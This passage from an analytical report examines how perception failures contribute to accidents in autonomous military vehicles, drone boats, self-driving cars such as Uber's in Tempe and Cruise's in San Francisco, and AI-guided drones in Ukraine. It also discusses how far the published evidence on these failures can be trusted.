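Fletcher and colleagues conclude that Talos would have yielded if it had registered Skynet as moving, so correct perception would have prevented the collision. But the accident also depended on the map bug, because without it Talos would have stayed in the queue. The accident is little evidence of how often learned perception fails, because the perception faults were not in trained models. Both trackers clustered laser points, filtered them and applied limits that engineers had chosen.

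The researchers later tried a vehicle detector on Talos's recordings. It detected Skynet and the chase car in only a fraction of the frames and also reported vehicles among trees and clutter. They thought the detector might have helped Talos start tracking Skynet sooner, but even perfect recognition would not have shown when a stopped car was about to pull away.

### Puddles, slopes and safety observers

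The US Army's robotic combat vehicle trials were mostly tests of remote control. At Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, soldiers in two modified Bradley fighting vehicles controlled four uncrewed vehicles converted from old M113 personnel carriers. They could control them from up to 2,000 metres away, but struggled to reach that distance in dense forest.

After about a month of testing, officials praised how well soldiers could spot enemy positions through the vehicles' cameras, but judging the ground was harder. Jeffrey Langhout, who ran the Army's ground vehicle research centre, told reporters that no sensor on the vehicles could distinguish a shallow puddle from one 8 feet deep, according to Aerotech News. The National Research Council had described the same weakness in 2002. A remote operator can't look for tracks leading out of the water or get out and test it with a stick, as a driver on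 the spot might.

Sergeant Matthew Morris said that operators could not see far enough down steep ground to keep a vehicle from overturning. If a camera's view extends no lower than 15 degrees below the horizontal, then on flat ground, from a height of 2 metres, it first shows the surface about 7.5 metres ahead. At the top of a long slope that falls away at 20 degrees, it does not show the slope at all until the vehicle has begun to tip forward. Brigadier General Richard Coffman added that a driver who feels soft sand changes to a lower gear, and that the robots would need the same sensitivity.

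These were gaps in what the sensors measured or what the operator could see, rather than accidents, and better training data would not have filled them. In a second trial at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2022, the Army tested whether its vehicles could identify and avoid obstacles and fire on the move. Military Times reported that a safety observer followed every vehicle. Lieutenant Colonel Chris Orlowski, the project manager, said that the Army needed to move away from using observers this way before it could field such vehicles, and called safety an often overlooked barrier to full autonomy.

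During a field trial, an observer can prevent an accident by stopping the vehicle, for example a few metres short of a ditch. An accident-free trial is therefore almost no evidence of how the vehicle would have performed alone. It is more useful to know how often the observer had to intervene, and why.

The Army still uses safety drivers for easier work. In November 2026 it began testing self-driving cars and vans for errands around its bases. El Cronista's *Robotaxis could be coming to US Army bases* reports that people would first drive the vehicles for several weeks to map approved routes, and each would then carry a safety driver during testing. The routes follow ordinary roads and leave out places such as the airfield and the ammunition supply points.

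### RACER, from the Mojave Desert to Fort Knox

DARPA started RACER in 2021 to test whether learned perception could drive combat-sized vehicles off road at useful speeds. Teams from Carnegie Mellon University, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and the University of Washington received vehicles with the same sensors and computers, so that differences in performance would come mainly from their software. The first two experiments took place in California in 2022. DARPA's *RACER’s Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022) described the aim as keeping pace with vehicles that people drive in realistic situations.

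The third experiment, at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert in March 2023, was the first with nobody aboard, though a safety operator watched from a chase vehicle. DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) reports more than 55 completed runs, 246 miles (396 km) covered in 24.6 hours, and speeds of up to about 25 miles an hour. The average speed was therefore 10 miles an hour. Rocks, bushes, ditches and trees hindered the vehicles, and DARPA noted that some of these could disable a vehicle completely.

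Later that year the programme moved to army training areas in Texas, with trees, creek crossings and partly hidden ditches. The teams had never seen the area or any sensor data from it, and DARPA gave them no practice runs, so this was a better test of domain shift than most. According to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024), vehicles with nobody aboard completed over 30 runs, covering more than 150 miles (240 km) at up to 30 miles an hour, and did equally well at night.

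At 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres a second), a vehicle with a reaction time of half a second needs about 25 metres to stop with good grip, and about 43 metres on wet grass. At those distances, a ditch a metre wide is a very thin line in the sensor's view. *AlphaTruck* (2026), which describes a one-fifth-scale off-road truck, reports a similar problem. The truck's software works only up to about 10 metres a second. Beyond that, the vehicle's own motion smears the sensor data and degrades its position estimate, and the sensors do not reach far enough ahead to leave time to react.

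The Texas result is impressive, but neither DARPA announcement gives the number of times safety operators intervened, which is needed to judge how safe the driving was. Reducing interventions was one of DARPA's own goals for the second phase. The published results for the 246 miles at Fort Irwin are consistent with 5 interventions, or one every 49 miles, but also with 50, or one every 5 miles. The announcements also give the number of runs completed but not the number that teams started.

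NASA JPL's *JPL RACER completes Experiment 5* (2024) claimed new speed and distance records for its team. By the eighth and last experiment, back at Fort Irwin, the software included neural networks that predict ground the sensors cannot yet see. DARPA compares this to a driver who crests a hill without braking because roads usually continue on the other side. The software is also meant to become more cautious when the evidence is limited or unusual. DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026) says that engineers can now retrain a model for new terrain in a day, while earlier systems took weeks. It gives no speeds or failures for the final experiment, so there is no public measure of how well the software handled terrain that differed from its predictions.

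Soldiers used the vehicles in two exercises in late 2025. At Fort Hood in October, a 12-ton tracked RACER vehicle demonstrated mine clearing with a rocket that pulls an explosive line across a minefield. Janes reported that soldiers had been rehearsing since the start of the month. If the vehicle practised on the same ground, its success is weaker evidence that it would work on unfamiliar ground. In November, a cavalry regiment playing the enemy in an exercise at Fort Irwin sent smaller RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. One of the regiment's sergeants called the system "great", but this opinion doesn't measure how well it performed.

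On 15 October 2026, four driverless vehicles searched for targets together at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in an exercise requested by US European Command. OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which relays a US Army article, describes it as the first complete test of the system from satellite picture to ground. The operator received a simulated tip and sent the vehicles to the area by marking a grid square on a passable corridor. The lead vehicle drove up a track, detected a possible target halfway up a hill and stopped for orders. Two others moved up to cover it, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 275 metres away.

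*Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes an exercise with robots that can hunt targets and coordinate attacks. The vehicles searched and moved, but a human operator decided whether to fire. For each detection, the operator received a cropped picture of what the vehicle had found. Jason Gregory, a DARPA adviser, said the vehicles "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger" (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*).

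That check does little to prevent collisions. An operator who receives a picture of a tree can refuse to fire at it. If the detector misses a person lying in the track, the operator receives no picture, and nobody approves individual steering decisions. Operators watched the vehicles' movements from a control room, but neither account gives the number of times they intervened. The accounts also disagree on speed. Tom's Hardware reports that the vehicles can now drive off road at least as fast as a person can, while OKDIARIO, citing the programme's official page, describes this as the minimum goal. Testers planned another exercise, with serving soldiers, for December.

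### Trials that leave perception out

A vehicle can drive itself outdoors without sensing its surroundings. In the trials in *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), a full-size Polaris MRZR, a light military off-road vehicle, steered itself over rough ground with a safety driver aboard. Its only sensor was a combined satellite and inertial unit, and the researchers had surveyed the terrain and loaded the obstacles into the software beforehand. The successful trials show that the planner and steering can handle known hazards without tipping the vehicle over, but they did not test whether the vehicle could find hazards. The researchers recorded every trial as either a success or a takeover by the safety driver, a kind of count the RACER announcements do not include.

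Simulated exercises can leave out even more. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) describes an Army Research Laboratory study in which 13 soldiers ran a mixed force of crewed and robotic vehicles and aircraft for two weeks. Their reported workload stayed stable as missions became more complex. Because the exercise was simulated, the study could test how people manage such a force but not how its vehicles perform in mud.

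Faults can also arise after perception, in the software that moves the vehicle. In October 2026, the manufacturer BAE Systems showed a self-driving version of the AMPV, the Army's new tracked personnel carrier. Bill Sheehy, a vice president at the company, said in *BAE Systems Rolls Out New Autonomous AMPV* (Defense Daily, 2026) that an early surprise was that the autonomy software did not account for the extra power a heavy tracked vehicle needs to turn. A car slows down for a turn, but a tracked vehicle pivots by driving one track backwards.

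Sheehy reported no crash and said the vehicle was not yet fully autonomous. The company hoped to give a first demonstration in February 2027. This fault could look like a perception failure. Suppose the detector finds a parked truck, the map shows it in the right place and the planner chooses a curve that clears it by a metre. If the software cuts power in the turn as it would in a car, the carrier runs wide and hits the truck. To an observer, it would look as though the detector had missed it. DARPA guarded against this confusion by first running its own tracked vehicle along set routes for more than 30 miles so that engineers could test the basic controls.

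### The kerbs a ground robot missed

University researchers tend to publish their failures in more detail. Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues worked with the Army Research Laboratory on a drone and a small wheeled robot that carry out missions together (*Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments*, 2025). A person types a request, such as to check reports of nearby construction, and a language model on a remote server turns it into a list of things to look for and places to go. The drone flies ahead, uses trained models to find roads and objects in its pictures, and sends the ground robot a map of points joined by routes the robot should be able to drive along.

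When the researchers checked two of the drone's maps, they found that 11 of 106 lines did not follow drivable ground, in some cases because the trained model had marked a building as road. If errors were independent and occurred at that rate, a route of ten lines would include at least one bad line about two thirds of the time.

The ground robot had a way to correct this. If its controller could not get past an obstacle on a line, the planner deleted the line and chose another route. It deleted 8 lines in one mission and 15 in the other. A wall triggers this correction because the robot's laser scanner detects it, but kerbs, potholes and puddles were often missing from the robot's obstacle map. When a kerb was missing, the planner kept the line and the robot tried to drive over the kerb until the safety operator took control. Talos may have had the opposite problem in 2007. An MIT team member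 suspected that its software treated the mounds of earth along a dirt road as obstacles to avoid.

In these two missions, the robot drove itself for 90 and 93 per cent of the time, over distances of 765 and 695 metres. People drove for about three and a half minutes of the first mission and just under three minutes of the second. They took over because of moving buses and trucks as well as small obstacles. The percentages somewhat overstate how well the robot drove, since a takeover that prevents a crash may last only a few seconds.

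The robot could not detect ditches. In separate tests, the researchers gave it a map made from satellite images, partly to keep it away from ditches. One of those missions failed when a gust blew leaves around the laser scanner. The software estimated the robot's motion from the scans, and the moving leaves corrupted the estimate beyond recovery. In another mission, a search for people, the robot found five and reported one who was not there, and its tracker never registered a sixth who was in view.

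Of the trials here, this one gives the clearest published evidence of a perception fault that could have caused a crash. A trained model contributed by putting false roads in the drone's map, though the robot's laser-based obstacle map was what missed the kerbs. The operator stepped in and the robot was slow, averaging about a third of a metre per second, so there was no serious accident.

### The Navy's two boat accidents in 2025

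In the summer of 2025, the US Navy had two accidents within a few weeks while testing drone boats. On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel built by BlackSea Technologies when the vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. The captain went into the water, was rescued, and declined medical attention.

The second accident happened off California in July, during a test to show off the Pentagon's leading autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos and reported in August that the boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled boat from the footage as an apparent Saronic Corsair and the other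 as an apparent BlackSea GARC. The GARC approached at high speed, struck a wave just before the impact and seemed to continue on its course afterwards.

A person with direct knowledge of the matter told Reuters that a combination of software failures and human error caused both accidents. The problems included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both boat companies declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause.

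The Maritime Executive attributes the accident under tow more specifically to a participant who sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". Better perception would not have helped, because staying safe under tow only required the boat to ignore or block a command to start its engine.

The cause of the July collision is harder to judge. The moving GARC hit a stationary Corsair in its path, which is consistent with a missed detection. The bow of a fast boat can lift and block a camera's view. But the GARC's detector may have found the Corsair without the warning reaching the software controlling the boat, which would fit the communication breakdown that Reuters' source described. The GARC can also be driven remotely, so a human operator may have been in control. Or someone may have sent it along a route expecting the Corsair to have moved by then.

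Neither Reuters nor The Maritime Executive presents evidence that a sensor or detector failed in either accident. The only explanation for the July accident comes from one anonymous source and is too general to rule out a perception fault, but the boat's logs could show whether there was one.

After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris. L3Harris supplied control software for some of the boats and said it stood behind the safety of its product. The timing suggests that officials had concerns about the software, but the pause does not establish what caused the collision, and the companies had commercial reasons to say little.

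### What organisers publish and what they keep

The MIT–Cornell collision has a full explanation because both vehicles belonged to universities, both teams agreed to share their data, and publishing the causes of failure helped their careers as researchers. MIT also put Talos's logs online. The public knows about the July boat collision because someone gave Reuters a video. Without it, the accident might have stayed unknown outside the programme, and there is no way to tell how many other accidents have stayed unknown.

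Official announcements can be partly promotional. DARPA's article about the end of RACER has a section addressed to private investors, and a company that shows a vehicle at a trade fair hopes to sell it. Such accounts can report distance and speed accurately but omit failed runs. The Army arranged for a third party to evaluate its 2020 trial, but planned to brief its senior leaders on the findings.

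After an accident, American forces often conduct a safety investigation in which they promise witnesses confidentiality to encourage them to speak freely, and they keep its conclusions on cause inside the service. A separate legal investigation may become public, but it may not examine the software in the same detail. The Pentagon's operational test office and the Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for Congress, can sometimes learn more by asking for data on failed runs and intervention counts that a press release omits. Their public reports may still leave out classified or commercially sensitive results.

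Calling a prototype aircraft "autonomous" can also mislead. An uncrewed jet may crash because of its engine, its flight controls or wrong data entered before take-off, none of which involves a camera or a trained model. A published account of a crash is therefore much more useful when it gives the cause.

This uneven disclosure makes it risky to compare vehicles by their known faults. Cladera and colleagues reported missed kerbs, bad map lines and a lost position for the small robot in the air-ground experiment, but almost no failures of RACER's much faster vehicles are public. This difference in reporting partly explains why the robot has more known faults. A fair comparison would need the distance each vehicle drove, how many times a person intervened, and what would probably have happened without those interventions.

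## What road-accident investigations show about perception failures

Crashes involving self-driving cars are the best public evidence of how learned perception contributes to serious accidents. When one of these cars hits someone on an American street, its sensor logs usually survive, and investigators from outside the company may get to read them, though some investigators are more independent than others. Armed forces rarely publish sensor logs or findings from their own accidents.

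### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving software hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that establishes causes without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

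The car had a laser scanner, eight radars and eleven cameras, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The car was travelling at about 45 miles an hour (20 metres a second) on a mapped test route that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Class given to the woman | Predicted path | Response |
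|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her |
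| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Warning sounds, plan to slow gently |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and past positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane, and it treated anything classed as "other" as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it could not determine at that moment which way the woman was moving. If a class lasted for a few readings, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane like traffic.

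Using her past positions would have corrected this error. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 4 metres in three seconds, the full width of a lane on that road. But the software never classed her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

The system tracked the woman until the impact, so it would have passed a laboratory test that measured only obstacle detection. The car also had enough time to stop, provided the system made a correct prediction within three and a half seconds of detecting her. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and made it build up gradually, over at least 1.4 seconds. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 20 metres a second, and it was that far from her a little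 over two seconds before the impact.

### The one-second delay and the operator

When the software recognised the emergency, the car could no longer stop in time without braking harder than Uber allowed. The software then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently.

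In that second the car travelled about 19 of the last 22 metres. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. If it had braked that hard at the start of that second, allowing 0.3 seconds for the brakes to take effect, it would have hit the woman at just under 20 miles an hour instead of 39. When the delay ended, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to use full automatic braking only if that would prevent a collision, not if it would only make one less severe.

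Uber relied on the operator for emergencies, but the car gave her no warning when the delay began. The first alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. She had looked down six seconds before the impact, just before the radar first detected the pedestrian, and looked up again about a second before it. Her phone was streaming a television programme. During the trip, she looked down towards where she had put the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving.

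In a later test at the same time of night, a police officer driving the car slowly could see a stand-in for the pedestrian from 194 metres away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

The crash investigation also blamed Uber's safety management. The car's operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. People become less watchful when they supervise an automated system for long periods without incident, an effect researchers call automation complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. The company had cameras facing its operators but seldom checked the recordings, although such checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in under a year.

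The perception failure was also a cause, in the sense that correct perception would probably have prevented the crash. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, to allow for people crossing the road anywhere, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and braked in time. Because Uber had changed several things at once, the result does not show which change mattered most.

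Volvo's emergency brake was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. When Volvo simulated the crash with the brake on, the car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and slowed to below 10 miles an hour before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real brake might have done worse. Even so, a separate and much simpler system could have acted on what Uber's software misinterpreted.

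### San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, one of them hit a woman, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines.

These investigators were less independent than the NTSB. Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. Parts of Exponent's report are redacted.

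The woman was crossing against the signal at a junction. While she was in the taxi's lane, the taxi accelerated towards her from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour, because a learned model predicted that she would clear the lane in time. She did clear it, but oncoming traffic then blocked her in the next lane, where a Nissan with a human driver struck her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. The taxi's software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but it did not account for collisions between other road users.

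The impact threw her towards the taxi. The taxi's software stopped tracking her two seconds before the taxi hit her, and after that recognised her only intermittently. She entered the taxi's lane about 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent found that the taxi would have avoided her if it had braked at that moment, but it sped up slightly and sent its braking command half a second later. It hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, and a front wheel ran over her before it stopped.

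After hitting a pedestrian, a Cruise robotaxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Its software had classed the frontal impact as a side collision, after which the taxi was supposed to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it had no need to pull over.

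The taxi's bodywork hid the woman from the laser scanners just when the software needed her position to judge the impact. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. The taxi stopped because her body made a wheel spin, which the software registered as a fault in the vehicle's movement. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 30 metres.

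Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the taxi accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan. That fits the period before the Nissan hit her, but Koopman's timeline shows that it is not true of the last two seconds. Exponent also found no hardware or software failure. Every part could therefore have worked as designed, in a situation the designers had not provided for.

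Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already dragging the woman. Fortune (2024) reports that investigators could not establish exactly what the staff saw. Koopman argues that the taxi should have waited for the remote staff before moving, and that a safety driver on board could have prevented the dragging.

Cruise recalled 950 copies of its collision-detection software, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator. The company's first two written reports to the agency had left out that its car dragged a pedestrian, and journalists saw a video that ended at the moment of impact. Even civilian investigators with the power to demand evidence can depend at first on what a company chooses to tell them.

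### Tesla and poor visibility

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns a run-time monitor, a separate check meant to detect when perception has become unreliable. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise, and it perceives the road only through cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, it added software to detect when conditions such as glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras' view and to warn the driver.

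NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in poor visibility in October 2024, and upgraded it to a more detailed engineering analysis in March 2026. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before the collision. Tesla's answers to the agency also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

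A driver can't compensate for degraded perception without knowing about it. If a car travelling at 30 metres a second gives a warning one second before impact, it will cover most of the remaining 30 metres before the driver begins to brake. Tesla estimated that an update to the monitor might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks how often the monitor misses poor visibility and how often it triggers without cause. It asks whether changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking also increased missed detections. The same trade-off had led Uber to delay its brakes. The letter also asks why Tesla changed one visibility warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime.

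Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. By mid-November 2026, news outlets had reported neither a recall nor an end to the investigation, so the defect remains an allegation. The new phase covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026), but this is only the number of vehicles with the software, which is not enough to calculate a crash rate. Tesla told the agency about gaps in its data that may have led to under-reporting. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) adds that redactions in the federal crash records limit what the public can learn from them.

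On 13 October 2026, a Tesla in Fairfield, California, drove through a motorway closure marked with cones and flares and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, but that investigators had not independently confirmed that the system was active. The crash therefore may or may not belong with these cases.

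### What carries over to military vehicles

A self-driving army truck has the same chain of detector, tracker, prediction and planner as these cars. If its predictions depend on an object's class, it can fail as Uber's car did. Its software might switch a soldier pushing a loaded handcart between "person" and "vehicle", and a boat's software might switch another vessel between "trawler" and "motor vessel". Uber's remedy of keeping an object's past positions when its class changes should work just as well off the road.

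Army engineers also face pressure to suppress false alarms. They may have even more reason than Uber's engineers to add a delay before braking or raise the threshold for it, because a needless stop under fire can be deadly.

Cruise's error could do more harm in a heavy military vehicle. The taxi stopped because a human body made its wheel spin, but a 12-ton tracked vehicle might not detect any resistance from a body. Soldiers also learn to drive out of an ambush instead of stopping in it. If engineers program the vehicle to do the same, it may drive on after an impact before anyone has checked what it hit.

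The Tesla crashes are most relevant to vehicles that depend on cameras. Many military prototypes also have laser scanners or radar, but a vehicle that has switched these off to stay hidden may have only its cameras, and would then need a working monitor.

Human supervision may be weaker in a military unit than it was in Tempe. Uber's operator had one car to watch, three weeks of training and a ban on using her phone. A soldier may have to watch several vehicles and answer a radio. Military discipline might help, but it would not give a remote supervisor more time. If connecting takes five seconds, as it may have done in San Francisco, a truck moving at 10 metres a second travels 50 metres before the supervisor is connected.

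There is also good reason to doubt the comparison. Uber's car failed on a mapped, lit and familiar road, and a vehicle without those advantages would probably be worse at detection. But the car also failed because of an assumption in its software that people cross at crosswalks. That assumption came from the road setting, and there would be no reason to include it in software written for open country.

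Speed can make accidents easier or harder to avoid for military vehicles than for road cars. DARPA's RACER vehicles averaged less than a quarter of the speed of Uber's car in their 2023 desert trial, which greatly shortens the braking distance. Fast boats and fixed-wing drones cannot rely on brakes. The three road cases provide no evidence about ditches, deep mud or overturning, and nobody in them was trying to deceive the sensors.

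Bystanders also differ between roads and military settings. A closed training area may have none, while people in a town under fire may lie flat, hide behind rubble or run from cover, and road data contains few examples of such behavior. The cases are strong evidence that these failures occur in complete, working vehicles, but much weaker evidence of which ones would matter most in a particular military vehicle.

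### Why civilian crash rates cannot be copied across

A crash rate depends on the surroundings as much as on the software. Over about a year and a half before the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's, usually from behind. An army truck alone on a forest track would have almost no accidents of that kind, however poor its perception.

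A military vehicle driving off road would avoid some of the accidents that self-driving cars have in cities, but it would have others. Suppose a self-driving car has one collision every 100,000 km on city streets, and nine in ten of these are other drivers running into it. Without other traffic, it would have one every million kilometres. If the same vehicle drives off road, meets a dangerous ditch every 10 km and notices one in a thousand too late, it will have an accident every 10,000 km. The city rate would be ten times too high for an empty track and ten times too low for one with ditches.

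Investigators also choose crashes because they are serious or fit a suspected defect, so three well-documented cases are weak evidence of how common such failures are. To calculate a rate, investigators would need the distance driven in each mode, which NHTSA was still requesting from Tesla in July 2026. An accident-free record has to be very long before it is strong evidence of safety.

A crash rate also applies only to the software and conditions that produced it. By the time Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had changed its prediction and braking software, put a second person back in each car and turned on Volvo's automatic emergency braking. The cars drove at no more than 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. These changes made Uber's earlier crash record a poor guide to the risk from even its own cars.

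## What is known from use in war

The war in Ukraine has exposed uncrewed vehicles to mud, smoke and jamming, which are missing from road data. Both armies use trained vision software, but the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes its use as limited to narrow tasks, such as locking on to a target or navigating without GPS. Most accounts of how well it works come from manufacturers, soldiers and intelligence services, all of whom have reasons to slant them. The software guides far more weapons than trucks, so the record mainly covers whether weapons hit their targets and includes little about collisions.

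### Locking on by camera

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from its nose. Many carry explosives and fly into their target. Russian jammers often protect a valuable vehicle out to 200 or 300 metres, so the pilot may lose control just before impact. Camera lock-on lets the drone finish the approach without the radio link.

CSIS describes how the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian module, guides a drone to its target. The pilot flies the drone to the area and searches the video for a target. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, the pilot switches to a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it is past the jamming. Once the pilot finds a target and turns on the lock, the software follows the chosen point in the image and steers the drone into it. The pilot therefore finds and chooses the target, and the software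 has to keep track of only one object. In a module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, one algorithm tracks the object, a second flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the object's outline.

According to Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the software on Russia's Molniya, a cheap winged drone made of foam and plywood, follows a moving object that contrasts with the background, without classifying it. It would follow a tractor as readily as a tank. If it switched to another vehicle that crossed in front of the first, it could not detect the error by comparing the vehicles' classes.

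The software steers only for an approach of 100 to 1,000 metres (Breaking Defense, 2025), which takes 4 to 40 seconds at 25 metres a second. Of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024, only about 10,000 (0.5 per cent) definitely had AI guidance. Russia seems to have spread the simpler kind more widely. Bondar writes that every mass-produced version of the Molniya now has it, and cites a report of about 2,200 launches of one version in September 2025.

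It is often hard to tell from outside whether software or a person was steering a vehicle. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe Russia's Lancet attack drone as finding its own targets, but Bondar writes that a separate reconnaissance drone finds them, people on the ground choose one, and the Lancet strikes it. A Lancet operator said in an interview that he can switch on an AI aid for the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet hitting a fast drone boat thought its flight path looked like that of a human-controlled drone.

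### How much it improves the hit rate

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations, and from Ukrainian companies that sell the navigation modules, agreed on these figures, but their agreement is weaker evidence than a count of recorded missions. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) repeats the figures a year later, but takes them from the CSIS study.

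The size of the improvement depends on the operator's skill. CSIS also reports that highly skilled operators succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without the software. A rate of 70 to 80 per cent with the software is about 1.4 to 2.7 times as high, which is less than the three to four times that CSIS gives for strikes in general.

The success rate also depends on which flights are counted. Suppose 100 drones take off, 40 get close enough for the pilot to lock on, and 30 of those hit. The success rate is 75 per cent if the count starts at lock-on and 30 per cent if it starts at take-off. Comparing the 75 per cent with a rate for hand-flown drones that counts every take-off would greatly exaggerate the benefit. Success is also loosely defined, since operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable" distance of the aim point. A drone aimed at a tank will probably hit it, but not necessarily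 in a place where the damage would destroy it.

Even an accurate hit rate would not measure how often the perception software is right. Hand-flown drones fail for many reasons, including jamming, video delays of two to three seconds, tired pilots and hills that block the radio signal. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces told CSIS that Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukraine's own drones. Lock-on helps largely because the drone no longer depends on the pilot and the radio link in the last part of the flight. The failures that remain with lock-on may include lost locks, but also drones that the enemy shot down and warheads that did not explode.

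Sources disagree about how well Ukraine's AI drones can hit moving targets. CSIS relays target speeds of up to 64 km/h for one Ukrainian module, ZIR, and 80 km/h for the VGI-9. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* states that the country's AI drones "can't hit moving trucks yet". Both could be true if they refer to different modules, or if the speeds come from testing and the article describes combat.

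UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* gives success rates "as high as" 95 per cent for interceptor drones with AI assistance. This is a best-case figure from a Ukrainian outlet. The visual task is also easier than tracking a truck under trees, because an aircraft against the sky usually has less around it to confuse a tracker.

### Navigating by stored pictures

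Ukraine's long-range attack drones have to cross a belt of Russian jamming about 60 km wide. An industry representative told CSIS that some carry a computer that compares the camera's view with stored satellite and terrain data, using trained models to recognise the landscape. Ukrainian officials would not discuss the technology.

People still do much of the planning and steering. Planners often give a drone more than 1,000 waypoints to keep it away from air defences. One operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that reportedly carries out up to 80 per cent of Ukraine's successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, described receiving a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages. The Lyutyi follows parts of its route by itself, but a person mainly steers the final approach.

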